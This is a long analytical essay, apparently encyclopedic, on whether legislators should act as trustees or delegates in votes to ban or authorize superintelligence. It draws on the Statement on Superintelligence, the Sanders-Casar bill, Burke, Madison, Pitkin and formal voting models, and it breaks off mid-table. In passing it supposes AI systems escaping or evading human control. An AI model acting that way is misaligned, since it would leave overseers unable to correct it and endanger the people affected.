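# Trustee versus delegate representation in legislative votes on superintelligence

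## The dispute and the vote it would apply to

Political theorists have long disagreed about what elected legislators owe the people who chose them. On the trustee view, voters choose a representative for their judgment, and the representative should vote for what seems right or best even when most constituents want something else. On the delegate view, the representative should find out what constituents want and vote for it. Edmund Burke's 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol is the best-known defense of the trustee view. Political scientists who later asked legislators how they saw their own job added a third term, "politico", for members who act as trustees on some votes and as delegates on others, often depending on how much their constituents care about the issue.

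The dispute would apply to a legislative vote on whether anyone may build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system. Some of the people trying to build one, and many researchers who study the risks, think it could escape human control, in which case later legislatures might be unable to correct the mistake. Others expect cures, cheaper goods and a lead over rival states, and see a ban as the greater mistake. Legislators would be deciding for constituents who mostly have not studied the matter, on evidence that experts interpret differently.

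### Free and imperative mandates

Constitutional law settles only part of this dispute. Most representative democracies use a free mandate, under which representatives may vote as they like once in office and instructions from voters have no legal force. Many of them forbid the alternative, an imperative mandate, under which voters give their representatives orders and may remove those who disobey. The French Constitution of 1791 was an early example. It made each deputy a representative of the whole nation, not of one department, and added that "no mandate can be conferred on them". Revolutionary assemblies in Paris briefly took up the imperative mandate in 1793, the Paris Commune revived it, and the Zapatistas in Mexico have also adopted it, but it remains rare in modern government.

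Under a free mandate, each member must choose whether to act as a trustee or a delegate, and can choose differently from one vote to the next. A member may follow the polls in the home district exactly, but no one can legally force the member to do so. Voters' only sanction is the next election. An advisory referendum informs the legislature and leaves the free mandate intact, while a binding one takes the decision away from members.

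### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with five Nobel laureates, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. Transformer, a news site whose publisher takes donations from the institute, contrasted this range of support with the mood in the White House. Its article *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and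 Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that the president's science policy director had recently dismissed existential risk from AI.

The signatories did not say who may declare that there is enough buy-in. An opinion poll, a general election, a referendum or a legislative vote might each show it, and these could easily give different results in the same month. The signatories set no threshold for "strong", so 51 percent and 75 percent are both defensible readings. It is also unclear whether the buy-in must come from Americans or from everyone the technology would affect. The scientific condition has the same gap, since no body has the authority to certify a consensus.

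Hardin's release gives a hint of the institute's own thinking. It used a national US poll to show that buy-in was missing, and the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, described that poll as asking humanity for permission. But even if a poll can show that the public hasn't consented, it may not be enough to grant consent. Respondents answer in minutes, usually without hearing the other side, and they know their answers have no direct effect. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, which covers the first condition but not the second.

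A trustee and a delegate could both sign the Statement in good faith. The trustee would reason that the public elected its legislators, so their vote counts as public buy-in. The delegate would answer that legislators may vote to lift the ban only after their constituents support lifting it. The wording "not lifted before" gives the trustee some further discretion, because it makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a legislature could accept that both are met and still keep the ban.

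### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. He announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23 with Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI systems until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Companies would have to send the department their plans before development and get its approval before public deployment,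 according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department, rather than Congress, would therefore rule on each advanced system that falls short of superintelligence.

Definitions of superintelligence differ, which matters especially to a delegate because a constituent might want a ban under one definition and not under another. The Future of Life Institute defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar that predates the bill's introduction, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, plus any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a far lower bar than greatly exceeding it. Cappelletti and Roll Call, writing about the bill as unveiled, give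 only "exceeds". Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025, S. 2938, uses another definition, which congressdocket summarizes as superhuman cognitive performance combined with long-term autonomous operation.

The Sanders-Casar bill would ban more than superintelligence. It would outlaw any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece by Del Schlangen, points out that the sponsors' own press release described current models as able to automate such research, and concludes that the bill would ban AI already in use. The objection has force because the sponsors supplied its premise. It also makes any future roll call harder to interpret, since a member could oppose superintelligence and still vote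 no over the precursor list, the prison terms or the new department. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI took roughly that position in September, when he praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Other opponents reject the bill's aim. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would mean giving up medical breakthroughs and higher productivity.

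The sponsors' summary, unlike the Statement, sets no condition for lifting the ban. It also doesn't provide for a popular vote. Yet Sanders has said from the start that the public should decide. "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future," he said in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban by ordinary statute, without consulting the public.

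Congress has not voted on any of these proposals. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not moved by December 2, when Sanders gave a floor speech calling AI a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders will reintroduce the legislation in 2027 (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*). Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will then control which bills reach the floor. Casar has also proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, hoping for some Republican support. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", could veto either bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override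 him.

The position in other countries is less clear. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that lawmakers in the United Kingdom are campaigning for a ban, and quotes one who warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", but it does not report a parliamentary vote. ControlAI, a pressure group, is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

### Authorization votes, prohibition votes and the default

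Two kinds of vote could settle whether building superintelligence is legal. In an authorization vote, the law already forbids building it and the legislature decides whether to permit it. In a prohibition vote, building it is legal and the legislature decides whether to forbid it. The arguments might be identical in both, but a failed bill leaves the law as it was, so a deadlock keeps building illegal in the first case and legal in the second.

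The default can decide the outcome when a bill needs more than a simple majority. Let *x* be the share of legislators who would permit building, assume the rest would forbid it, and let *q* be the share of votes a bill needs to pass. An authorization bill passes only if *x* is at least *q*. A prohibition bill passes only if 1 − *x* is at least *q*, so *x* must be at most 1 − *q*. Between those two values, neither bill can pass and the default applies. If a bill needs 60 percent, the default applies whenever support for building is between 40 and 60 percent, as it is likely to be in a divided chamber.

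Real legislatures widen that range, since a committee chair, a second chamber or a president can each stop a bill. They can also make it lopsided. If Trump vetoed a bill prohibiting superintelligence, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, so a little over a third of the members of either chamber could keep building it legal. If the law already prohibited building it and Trump favored a bill to permit it, that bill would only need to pass both chambers in the ordinary way.

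The United States has the permissive default today. While the Sanders-Casar bill sat in committee, companies could keep working toward superintelligence without any member of Congress having to vote for it. Sanders has proposed the opposite default for AI data centers. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, whose findings quote the Statement on Superintelligence, was introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026, and went to the same Commerce Committee. It would halt construction of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that meet a list of aims, including federal review of AI products before release and a power for affected communities to approve or reject a data center. One of those laws must also contain a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium". If Congress did nothing, the halt would continue.

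If a prohibition vote succeeds, a later legislature would therefore face an authorization vote. The Statement's signatories are asking for both votes, in that order, and their buy-in condition applies only to the authorization vote.

### When the public and legislators want different things

When legislators and constituents agree, trustees and delegates vote the same way. Sanders could therefore use both kinds of argument in the December speech. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes him as saying that Congress "must start listening to the American people", a delegate's appeal, and that he "would rather be safe than sorry" even if the experts' fears prove misplaced, a trustee's appeal.

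Trustees and delegates would vote differently under divergence, when a majority of the public and a majority of legislators want opposite outcomes on the same question. This can happen in two directions. The public may oppose superintelligence while legislators would permit it, perhaps because they fear that China will build it first, expect large medical and economic gains, or have campaigns that the industry pays for. This is the more pressing case for now because, in the American poll released with the Statement, 64 percent wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. It is harder to tell whether most members of Congress would permit it, since a bill stuck in committee is little evidence of what the whole chamber wants.

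The reverse case, in which the public would permit superintelligence and legislators would refuse, is hypothetical at present. It is easy to imagine, though, after AI has spent some years delivering popular medicines and cheaper services while members of an intelligence committee have heard classified briefings about systems that evaded control.

The default determines who has to act in each case.

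| Who wants what, and how members vote | Law forbids building (authorization vote) | Law allows building (prohibition vote) |
|---|---|---|
| Public refuses, legislators would permit; members vote as trustees | Building becomes legal | Building stays legal |
| Public refuses, legislators would permit; members vote as delegates | Building stays illegal | Building becomes illegal |
| Public would permit, legislators refuse; members vote as trustees | Building stays illegal | Building becomes illegal |
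| Public would permit, legislators refuse; members vote as delegates | Building becomes legal | Building stays legal |
| Deadlock | Building stays illegal | Building stays legal |

Under today's law, trustees who want to permit superintelligence against the public's wishes can leave a bill against it in committee, and no recorded vote exists for an opponent to use at the next election. Under an authorization rule, the same members would have to cast a recorded vote for superintelligence. Readers can also use the table to check someone's motives for favoring trustees or delegates. Someone who favors trustees because they expect legislators to be more cautious than voters has to accept the first row as well as the third, and someone who favors delegates because they trust the public to refuse has to accept the fourth as well as the second.

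Voters could also decide the matter themselves in a referendum. A legislature's assent can be compared with a referendum on four criteria. The quality of deliberation is how well the people deciding hear and weigh the arguments before they choose. Accountability is whether anyone can make them answer for the choice afterwards, which is possible with a few hundred named legislators but hardly possible with millions of secret ballots. Information is what they know or can find out, including technical and classified evidence. Legitimacy is whether those who lose have good reason to accept the result.

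## Arguments from political theory for judgment and for instruction

### Burke's argument against instructions

Bristol elected Burke to Parliament in November 1774 together with Henry Cruger, who told the voters that he would obey their instructions. Burke explained in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* why he would not.

1. A representative owes constituents his judgment as well as his hard work, and must always put their interest before his own.
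2. Legislation is a matter of "reason and judgment, and not of inclination".
3. People reason well about a law only if they hear the arguments first and decide afterwards.
4. Binding instructions fix the decision before the discussion, and the people who issue them may be three hundred miles away from it.
5. Parliament is the assembly of one nation with one interest, so a local opinion that conflicts with the good of the whole should not prevail.
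6. Therefore a representative should take constituents' opinions very seriously, and should still vote by his own judgment when it differs from theirs.

Burke conceded to the voters that if government were a matter of will, theirs "without question, ought to be superior". A vote on superintelligence is partly a matter of will. Evidence and reasoning bear on whether a system would escape human control, but how much danger to accept in exchange for cures for disease is closer to a preference. So even someone who accepts Burke's whole argument could leave part of this decision to constituents.

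Burke's point about distance is weaker now that constituents can watch a committee hearing live, though few do. They still cannot attend a classified briefing. His argument also supports only legislators who hear the arguments before deciding. A member who skips the hearings and votes as party leaders decided months earlier has made the decision before the discussion, which is what Burke accused instructing voters of doing.

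The claim that the nation has one interest depends on an unusual idea of what an interest is. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, explains that Burke thought of interests as objective facts, few in number and mostly economic, which an able elite could discover. Birmingham elected no members of its own, but Burke thought Bristol's members could represent it "virtually" because both cities shared the trading interest. This idea works well for the danger of extinction because everyone has an interest in staying alive. A member from Ohio who votes to prevent extinction also serves people in Nairobi, who have no vote in Congress. But people's interests conflict on other questions about superintelligence. A patient with an incurable disease may benefit from faster development, while a translator may lose their livelihood even if the technology works perfectly, so there is no single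 interest for an elite to discover.

Most legislators, like most of their constituents, are not experts on superintelligence and depend on what AI researchers tell them. Any advantage legislators have over their constituents comes from time, staff and access to evidence.

ECPPEC's *Bristol*, a constituency history from a research project on eighteenth-century elections, reports that Burke's politics were unpopular in the city and that he had to withdraw from the contest of 1780. An editor's note to the Library of Economics and Liberty's edition of *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol* adds that he had angered constituents by acting against their wishes, and that he then accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, and kept it until he retired in 1794. The threat of defeat restrains legislators less when they can expect another seat or a good job afterward.

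### Madison's filter

James Madison, defending the proposed US Constitution in 1787, gave a different reason to let representatives decide. In *Federalist No. 10* he wrote that representation can "refine and enlarge the public views" by passing them through a chosen body of citizens. He added that the effect may be the opposite, because corrupt or prejudiced men can win elections and then betray their voters. His remedy was a large republic, where a bad candidate has more voters to fool and a single faction is less likely to become a majority.

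The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* discusses Madison under the delegate view, citing his description of representative government as a delegation to a few citizens "elected by the rest" and his warning that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." Both sides can cite him, because he thought representatives could improve on public opinion but designed institutions on the assumption that they often wouldn't.

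*Federalist No. 63*, which historians usually attribute to Madison, argues that a senate should resist the public during a passing error or passion, but that "the cool and deliberate sense of the community" should prevail in the end. If an AI accident frightened voters into demanding a ban, or a new cancer drug made them eager to lift one, a senator who followed Madison would wait to see whether the mood lasted. Waiting is fairly safe if the law forbids building superintelligence, but under today's permissive default it has the same effect as a vote for the industry. If the public has rejected superintelligence for several years, its opposition is no longer a passing mood, and Madison's argument gives the senator no reason to resist it.

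Madison worried less about factions that lack a majority, since the rest of the legislature can outvote them. But a minority friendly to the industry can prevent a vote on prohibiting superintelligence by keeping the bill in committee.

### Equality and distrust of a governing class

Madison's opponents, the Anti-Federalists, expected Congress to fill up with rich men who knew little about ordinary life. Melancton Smith told New York's ratifying convention in 1788 that representatives should resemble the people they represent. He warned against a "natural aristocracy", a term Burke used as praise. The next year the House of Representatives debated whether what became the First Amendment should include a right to instruct representatives, and voted against it 41 to 10. Madison opposed the right and asked what a member should do if constituents instructed him to violate the Constitution.

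Distrust of a governing class applies more to some outcomes of superintelligence than to others. Legislators would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so they share the public's interest in preventing one. Their interests differ from the public's if superintelligence stays under control, because whoever controls it could gain enormous power over everyone else. Officials might want that power for their own government, and legislators might want the industry's campaign money long before anyone builds superintelligence. The same distrust applies when legislators refuse something the public wants, since they might be protecting their own position from a technology that would make people need them less. Following the polls only partly solves the problem, because a company that can donate to a legislator can also advertise to voters.

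The argument from political equality supports instruction even if legislators are trustworthy. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on whether a superintelligence could legitimately govern people, uses the philosopher Thomas Christiano's principle that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognize. This is a reason for democracy even when experts know better, so a defender of instruction can grant that a senator is better informed than the voters and still object to the senator overruling them. Overruling a public that refuses superintelligence would give a few hundred legislators' judgment more weight than everyone else's on whether they all live or die.

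A trustee would reply that every citizen had an equal vote in choosing those few hundred people. That is a good reply for ordinary laws, because there are many of them and people who lose on one can hope to win on another. It is weaker for a vote that might matter more than all the others together. But equality doesn't fully justify instruction either. Christiano himself, in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), wanted citizens to choose society's aims and legislators to choose the means.

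### Consent to a risk of death

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who asks permission to jump a bridge that has started to lift. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Häggström writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, by contrast, has asked permission from few or none of the eight billion people whose lives the company may be risking. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a Truthdig opinion piece, makes the same complaint more angrily.

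Both complaints are about companies, and a legislative vote would partly answer them because elected representatives would have given permission. The case for instruction goes further because it rests on the principle that nobody may risk other people's lives for gain without their permission. Superintelligence might kill constituents, and they did not permit that risk merely by electing a legislator, perhaps because of a promise about taxes. So legislators may authorize it only if their constituents agree. This is the best rationale for the Statement's demand for "strong public buy-in".

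Instruction is difficult because constituents disagree. Häggström takes up a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person has a veto, as patients do over their own operations, one refusal stops any large project, and most technical progress would have been impossible. If they don't, some people face the risk without having consented. A delegate who votes for superintelligence because 60 percent of the district wants it overrules the other 40 percent. A referendum would also overrule the minority, and neither method would consult children or foreigners.

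Häggström concludes that medical consent is the wrong model and calls instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent". He means elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. A trustee could accept this, because the winners of such an election might still use their own judgment.

The argument from consent is also stronger when the public opposes building superintelligence and legislators would permit it than when the reverse is true. If the public refuses, the absence of consent is a strong objection to going ahead. If a majority is willing and legislators refuse, the majority can complain that it has lost a benefit, but it can't consent to the risk on behalf of the people who said no. A supporter of building would answer that refusal kills people too, namely patients who would have lived if superintelligence had found a cure. Anyone who thinks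 that letting people die is as bad as killing them should find this answer persuasive. Most people see some difference between the two, and on their view imposing the risk needs more justification than withholding the cure.

### Pitkin's demand for an explanation

Pitkin thought the trustee and delegate views were each partly right about what representation means, because a representative is more than a tool for carrying out orders but cannot entirely ignore the wishes of the people represented. She defined political representation as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". In her account, representatives must act independently, but they must not be persistently at odds with their constituents without a good explanation of why the constituents' wishes differ from their interests.

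One of her examples shows why copying constituents isn't enough. Jones is bad with numbers and sends a representative to a financial conference in his place. It would be silly for the representative to do what Jones would do there, since Jones would panic and probably choose wrongly. The representative must therefore do either what Jones wants or what is best for him. These usually coincide, because Jones wants to do well out of the conference. On superintelligence they can conflict. A constituent who wants a cure may reject the caution that keeps her alive. Fear of AI may also lead a constituent to reject a safe project that would have cured her.

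Pitkin's standard gives little help with a single vote if the test is whether a member is "persistently" at odds with constituents. A member who has followed the district faithfully for ten years and departs from it once hardly fails that test, yet that one vote could be the most important the member ever casts. The vote must therefore be judged almost entirely by the member's explanation, which should come beforehand, while constituents can still object. "Another country will build it first and you will be less safe" has the right form because it appeals to constituents' own interest and they can ask for the evidence. An appeal to the member's conscience alone would not meet the standard, because it doesn't explain how constituents have mistaken their interest.

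Secret evidence makes a trustee's vote harder to justify. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* cites John Rawls's requirement that those who exercise power justify it with reasons all citizens can use, and Jürgen Habermas's that laws come out of genuine public deliberation. The paper raises these requirements as objections to rule by an opaque machine, but they also count against a senator who says that a classified briefing settled the matter. Constituents would have to take the reason on trust, when the dispute is about whether to trust the senator.

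Pitkin never settled how to identify a constituent's objective interest, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Harel and Malchai, in *Vox Populi Vox Dei*, avoid part of this problem by asking representatives to judge from the perspective of the people they represent, even when that means voting against those people's actual convictions. Suppose most people in a district care most about their children's safety but believe that superintelligence is a marketing slogan. A member who thinks the danger is real could vote for a ban on their behalf, applying the constituents' values to better information than they have. The risk is that members will read their own preferences into their constituents' perspective.

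### Rehfeld's three questions

In "Representation Rethought" (2009), Andrew Rehfeld argued that "trustee" and "delegate" each combine three separate choices: whether representatives seek the good of the whole or of a part, whether they rely on their own judgment or their constituents', and how responsive they are to sanction, chiefly the threat of losing their seat. With two options for each choice, there are eight types of representative.

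| Whose good | Whose judgment | Response to sanction | A member who might fit on a superintelligence vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nation's | Own | Weak | A retiring senator who has read the classified evidence and votes for what seems best for the country |
| The nation's | Own | Strong | A member who thinks building would help the country but votes no to keep a marginal seat |
| The nation's | Constituents' | Weak | A member in a safe seat who asks constituents what would be best for the country and follows the answer on principle |
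| The nation's | Constituents' | Strong | A member who does the same and also fears defeat |
| The district's | Own | Weak | A member who believes AI companies will make the district rich and ignores local protests |
| The district's | Own | Strong | A member with the same belief who gives way when the protests threaten the seat |
| The district's | Constituents' | Weak | A member who promised to vote as a local survey directs, and would do so even in a safe seat |
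| The district's | Constituents' | Strong | A member who follows the local survey because opponents are waiting |

The retiring senator, the member who believes in the district's AI companies and the member who promised to follow a local survey could easily have the same constituents. The first two are trustees, since they rely on their own judgment, but they might vote in opposite ways because one is thinking about the country and the other about local jobs. A voter who wants a trustee should therefore ask whose good the candidate has in mind. The threat of defeat should be considered separately, because the member in the marginal seat privately reasons like a trustee but would vote exactly as a delegate would.

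Superintelligence also complicates Burke's distinction between the good of the whole and the good of a part. Burke took the whole to be the nation, but if superintelligence could kill everyone, the nation is only part of the affected population. A senator who accepts a small risk of extinction to keep America ahead of China is seeking the good of the whole as Congress understands it, but to people in other countries that is the good of only a part.

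### Mansbridge and the voters of the next election

Constituents' opinions change, and a legislator may try to act on what they will think later. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, called this anticipatory representation, in which members act on what they expect voters to reward at the next election. Mansbridge contrasted it with three other kinds. In promissory representation, members keep the promises of their last campaign; in gyroscopic representation, they follow their own principles and experience; and in surrogate representation, they act for people outside their districts. Sanders, whom only Vermont elects, is a surrogate when he speaks for people throughout the world.

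Campaign promises have the fault Burke found in instructions, because candidates make them before hearing the evidence. Legislators can avoid this by voting for what they expect the public to want at the next election. A House member who votes on superintelligence in 2027 will face voters in November 2028, who by then may have seen a serious accident or a popular new medicine. The member could therefore vote against current polls and still be trying to please the public. This can be a decent way to represent people, especially if the member spends the time before the election giving constituents evidence and listening to their objections, but it can also be an excuse to spend that time manipulating them.

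But anticipating how voters will react at the next election is a bad guide when the risk is extinction. Suppose a member thinks that superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone before the next election and a 90 percent chance of making voters happy. A member who cares only about re-election will vote to permit building it, because voters will be happy in every case where the election takes place. A delegate who follows present opinion doesn't make this mistake, and neither does a trustee who cares about constituents for their own sake. Formal models of re-election incentives quantify related distortions, though usually for policies after which there is still a next election.

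Anticipating the next election may also make members too cautious. If the public would permit superintelligence but a member expects a minor accident before the election, the member can avoid blame by voting no, even if the long-run benefits would be large.

### Decisions that voters cannot undo

Trustees usually answer the charge of arrogance by pointing out that voters can use the next election to replace members who misuse their judgment. Andeweg and Thomassen (2005), in *Modes of Political Representation*, distinguish control before a decision from control after it, and this answer relies entirely on control afterwards. On this view, the prospect of removal should make members careful, and their successors can repair any damage.

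If a superintelligent system escapes human control, a new legislature may be unable to stop it, and there may be no further elections. Even a system that people could switch off might leave behind knowledge that no statute can erase. Irreversibility also weakens a general reason for accepting majority rule, which is that people who lose one vote can campaign to win the next.

However, the irreversible step is building a superintelligence, not voting to authorize it. If developers need three years after authorization to build one, voters have at least one chance to elect a House that might change the law. That chance disappears if developers are almost finished when the legislature votes. Even with three years, the chance is smaller than it looks, because building would by then be the default.

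Defenders of trustee representation can offer a better defense than the next election, because voters' mistakes would be irreversible too. If a referendum wrongly permitted superintelligence, no later referendum could bring it back under control. Irreversibility makes it more important to decide correctly, but it doesn't show whether legislators or voters are more likely to do so. If legislators do hear more of the evidence and weigh it more carefully, their judgment is most valuable when a decision is permanent.

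Such a trustee still needs some form of control, and it must come before the decision. Mansbridge (2011), replying to Rehfeld, proposed replacing the idea of a trustee with a "selection model", in which voters choose representatives who already share their aims and then leave them fairly free. *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* describes a matching form of accountability, in which representatives give reasons and discuss them with voters, with little reliance on monitoring or punishment. On superintelligence, voters would have to know before the election what candidates think about it. A legislature could also require an authorization bill to pass twice with a general election in between, as Sweden's parliament normally must do with constitutional amendments. Legislators would then keep their free mandate, and voters could choose who exercises it before the final vote.

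A legislature can repeal a ban, so a mistaken ban is easier to correct than a mistaken authorization. A ban still has permanent costs, such as the deaths of patients waiting for treatments that it delays. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt, concedes that its plan would give up beneficial AI and America's technological lead, and would create some openings for authoritarian power. If a rival state builds superintelligence during an American ban, the ban won't have prevented the irreversible step. For both trustees and delegates, irreversibility therefore favors refusal most clearly when other countries are likely to refuse too.

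### Experts for the probability, citizens for the acceptable risk

One compromise between judgment and instruction is for experts to estimate the probability that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe and for citizens to decide what probability they would accept, since each group seems best suited to that part of the question. Legislators then permit building it only if the estimate is below the citizens' limit. This resembles Christiano's division between aims and means, and it follows from Burke's concession that voters should prevail in matters of will.

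The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has given such a limit a name, the "Faust parameter", and put his own at 2 percent, according to Häggström. A simple calculation shows what a limit like that implies. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *B* the benefit if building goes well and *L* the loss if it doesn't, both compared with not building. The expected benefit exceeds the expected loss only if

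(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Someone who considers the loss 49 times as large as the benefit should accept a risk of up to 1/50, or 2 percent. Someone who counts future generations may consider the loss millions of times larger, and no engineer can say which number a citizen should use. In Häggström's example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive means 8,000 expected deaths. If one also counts the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the same chance means 10 billion.

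The division lets a delegate ask constituents how much risk they would accept, even if they know nothing about machine learning, and lets a trustee use expert evidence without replacing constituents' values. It would work well if experts agreed that the risk was one in a billion, or that it was 50 percent, because almost any limit on acceptable risk would then give the same answer.

Experts currently disagree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that many people put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, while Häggström says there are no reliable estimates and judges current risks to be in double digits. Others find the idea far-fetched. If one respected panel estimates the risk at 0.5 percent and another at 15, a public limit of 2 percent doesn't determine how a legislator should vote, and whoever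 picks the panel in effect decides the vote. Picking the panel is a political choice on which citizens have made no decision.

Values also affect the estimate itself. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study human extinction, argues that abstract definitions and tools often hide moral assumptions. Deciding whether "catastrophe" includes a future in which people live comfortably but machines make every important decision is partly a moral judgment, and it could change the estimate severalfold. *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the tacit assumptions behind claims about existential risk from AI. The experts would therefore have to publish their definitions along with their estimates, and citizens would have to be able to reject a definition.

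The limit citizens set on risk also depends on facts. Aaronson accepts a 2 percent risk partly because so much else threatens humanity and AI might help prevent it. If those other dangers were smaller than he supposes, he would have reason to accept less. Citizens therefore need expert advice on what superintelligence might achieve and what would happen without it to set a sensible limit, even though this half of the decision was supposed to exclude experts.

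Häggström warns against applying the limit separately to each new model. If every release carries an independent 2 percent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. A legislature that applied a 2 percent limit to each release could follow its constituents' instructions exactly and still probably cause their deaths. The limit would have to cover the whole program, including foreign projects that the vote would encourage.

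So the division can't decide the vote on its own. It is more useful for finding out why legislators and constituents disagree.

### Overruling a refusal and overruling a permission

Suppose that constituents would accept a 2 percent risk, believe the risk is 10 percent and want superintelligence to stay illegal. A member who has studied the evidence and believes the risk is 0.5 percent disagrees with them only about a fact. Burke, Pitkin, and Harel and Malchai would all allow this member to vote for authorization, though Pitkin would insist on a full explanation. A second member agrees that the risk is 10 percent but thinks a lead over China is worth it. This member is overruling constituents about what their own lives are worth, and none of the arguments for judgment gives much support for that. The constituents' lack of consent counts against both members, but more heavily against the second.

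Suppose that constituents believe the risk is 0.5 percent and want building to go ahead. A member who has heard classified evidence and believes the risk is 8 percent has the same kind of factual disagreement with them, and has two further reasons to overrule them. People who oppose building haven't consented to the danger, and a later legislature can still permit building if this one refuses. A member who accepts the 0.5 percent estimate but would personally tolerate only 0.1 percent has a weaker case, but can still appeal to the interests of the unwilling minority and of foreigners who have no vote. The member who wants a lead over China can't make that appeal.

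By these arguments, a legislator needs a stronger justification to permit superintelligence when the public opposes it than to refuse it when the public wants it. The difference shrinks if a rival is close to building superintelligence anyway, or if deaths caused by delay count as heavily as deaths caused by an accident. This conclusion doesn't depend on legislators being wiser than voters, but a delegate who gives no weight to people outside the district has no reason to accept it.

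Members have a motive to present a disagreement about values as one about facts. A member who wants to permit superintelligence for the industry's sake can say that the risk is tiny. Constituents could guard against this by asking each member, before the vote, to put a number on both the risk they expect and the risk they would accept.

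## Formal models of when independent judgment serves voters

Voters cannot see what a legislator wants or knows, so the legislator can present a disagreement over values as a disagreement over facts. Economists and political scientists have modeled this problem since the 1970s, usually for ordinary policies. Their models give conditions under which voters do better with a trustee, a delegate or a referendum, and some of those conditions do not hold for superintelligence.

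### Maskin and Tirole's three ways to decide

Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), compared decisions made by direct public vote, by an elected official, and by an official whom voters cannot remove. They call the last of these a judge, but the model applies equally well to an appointed regulator, such as the head of the department that the Sanders-Casar bill would create.

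1. Someone makes two decisions, one before an election and one after it. Each has a right answer, meaning the option voters would choose if they knew all the facts.
2. Voters don't know the right answer, but they think one option is more likely to be right. That is the popular option, and *m* is the probability that it is right.
3. The official knows the right answer. With probability π the official shares voters' aims and wants the right answer too. Otherwise the official wants the opposite. Voters know π but cannot tell which kind of official they have.
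4. The official values making the choice they prefer and also values staying in office. Let δ be the value of staying in office divided by the value of making the preferred choice now.
5. Voters gain one point for each right decision.

A public that votes directly picks the popular option twice and scores 2*m* on average. An official who cannot be removed follows their own preference twice, which gives voters 2π.

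The result with an elected official depends on δ. Suppose voters cannot learn before the election whether the first decision was right. If δ is above 1, the official picks the popular option regardless of the facts and wins re-election. Unless the official also prefers the popular option, this is pandering, which means voting for what is popular to win re-election while believing it to be wrong. The voters' score is *m* + π, where π comes from the second decision, which the official makes without facing another election. If δ is below 1, the official makes the choice they prefer, voters re-elect only officials who chose the popular option, and the score is π[1 + π + 2*m*(1 − π)].

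Voters can have good reason to reward the popular choice even when they know the official is better informed. Suppose the popular choice is right with probability *m* = 0.6, and an official who has not yet made a decision shares voters' aims with probability π = 0.8. If officials follow their own preferences, one who made the popular choice shares voters' aims with probability 86 percent, and one who made the unpopular choice with probability 73 percent. An untried challenger shares them with probability 80 percent, so voters are right to replace an official who made the unpopular choice, even though 73 percent of the officials they remove this way made the right decision.

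With *m* at 0.6, voters get the following average number of right decisions out of two.

| Who decides | π = 0.55 | π = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The public, by direct vote | 1.20 | 1.20 |
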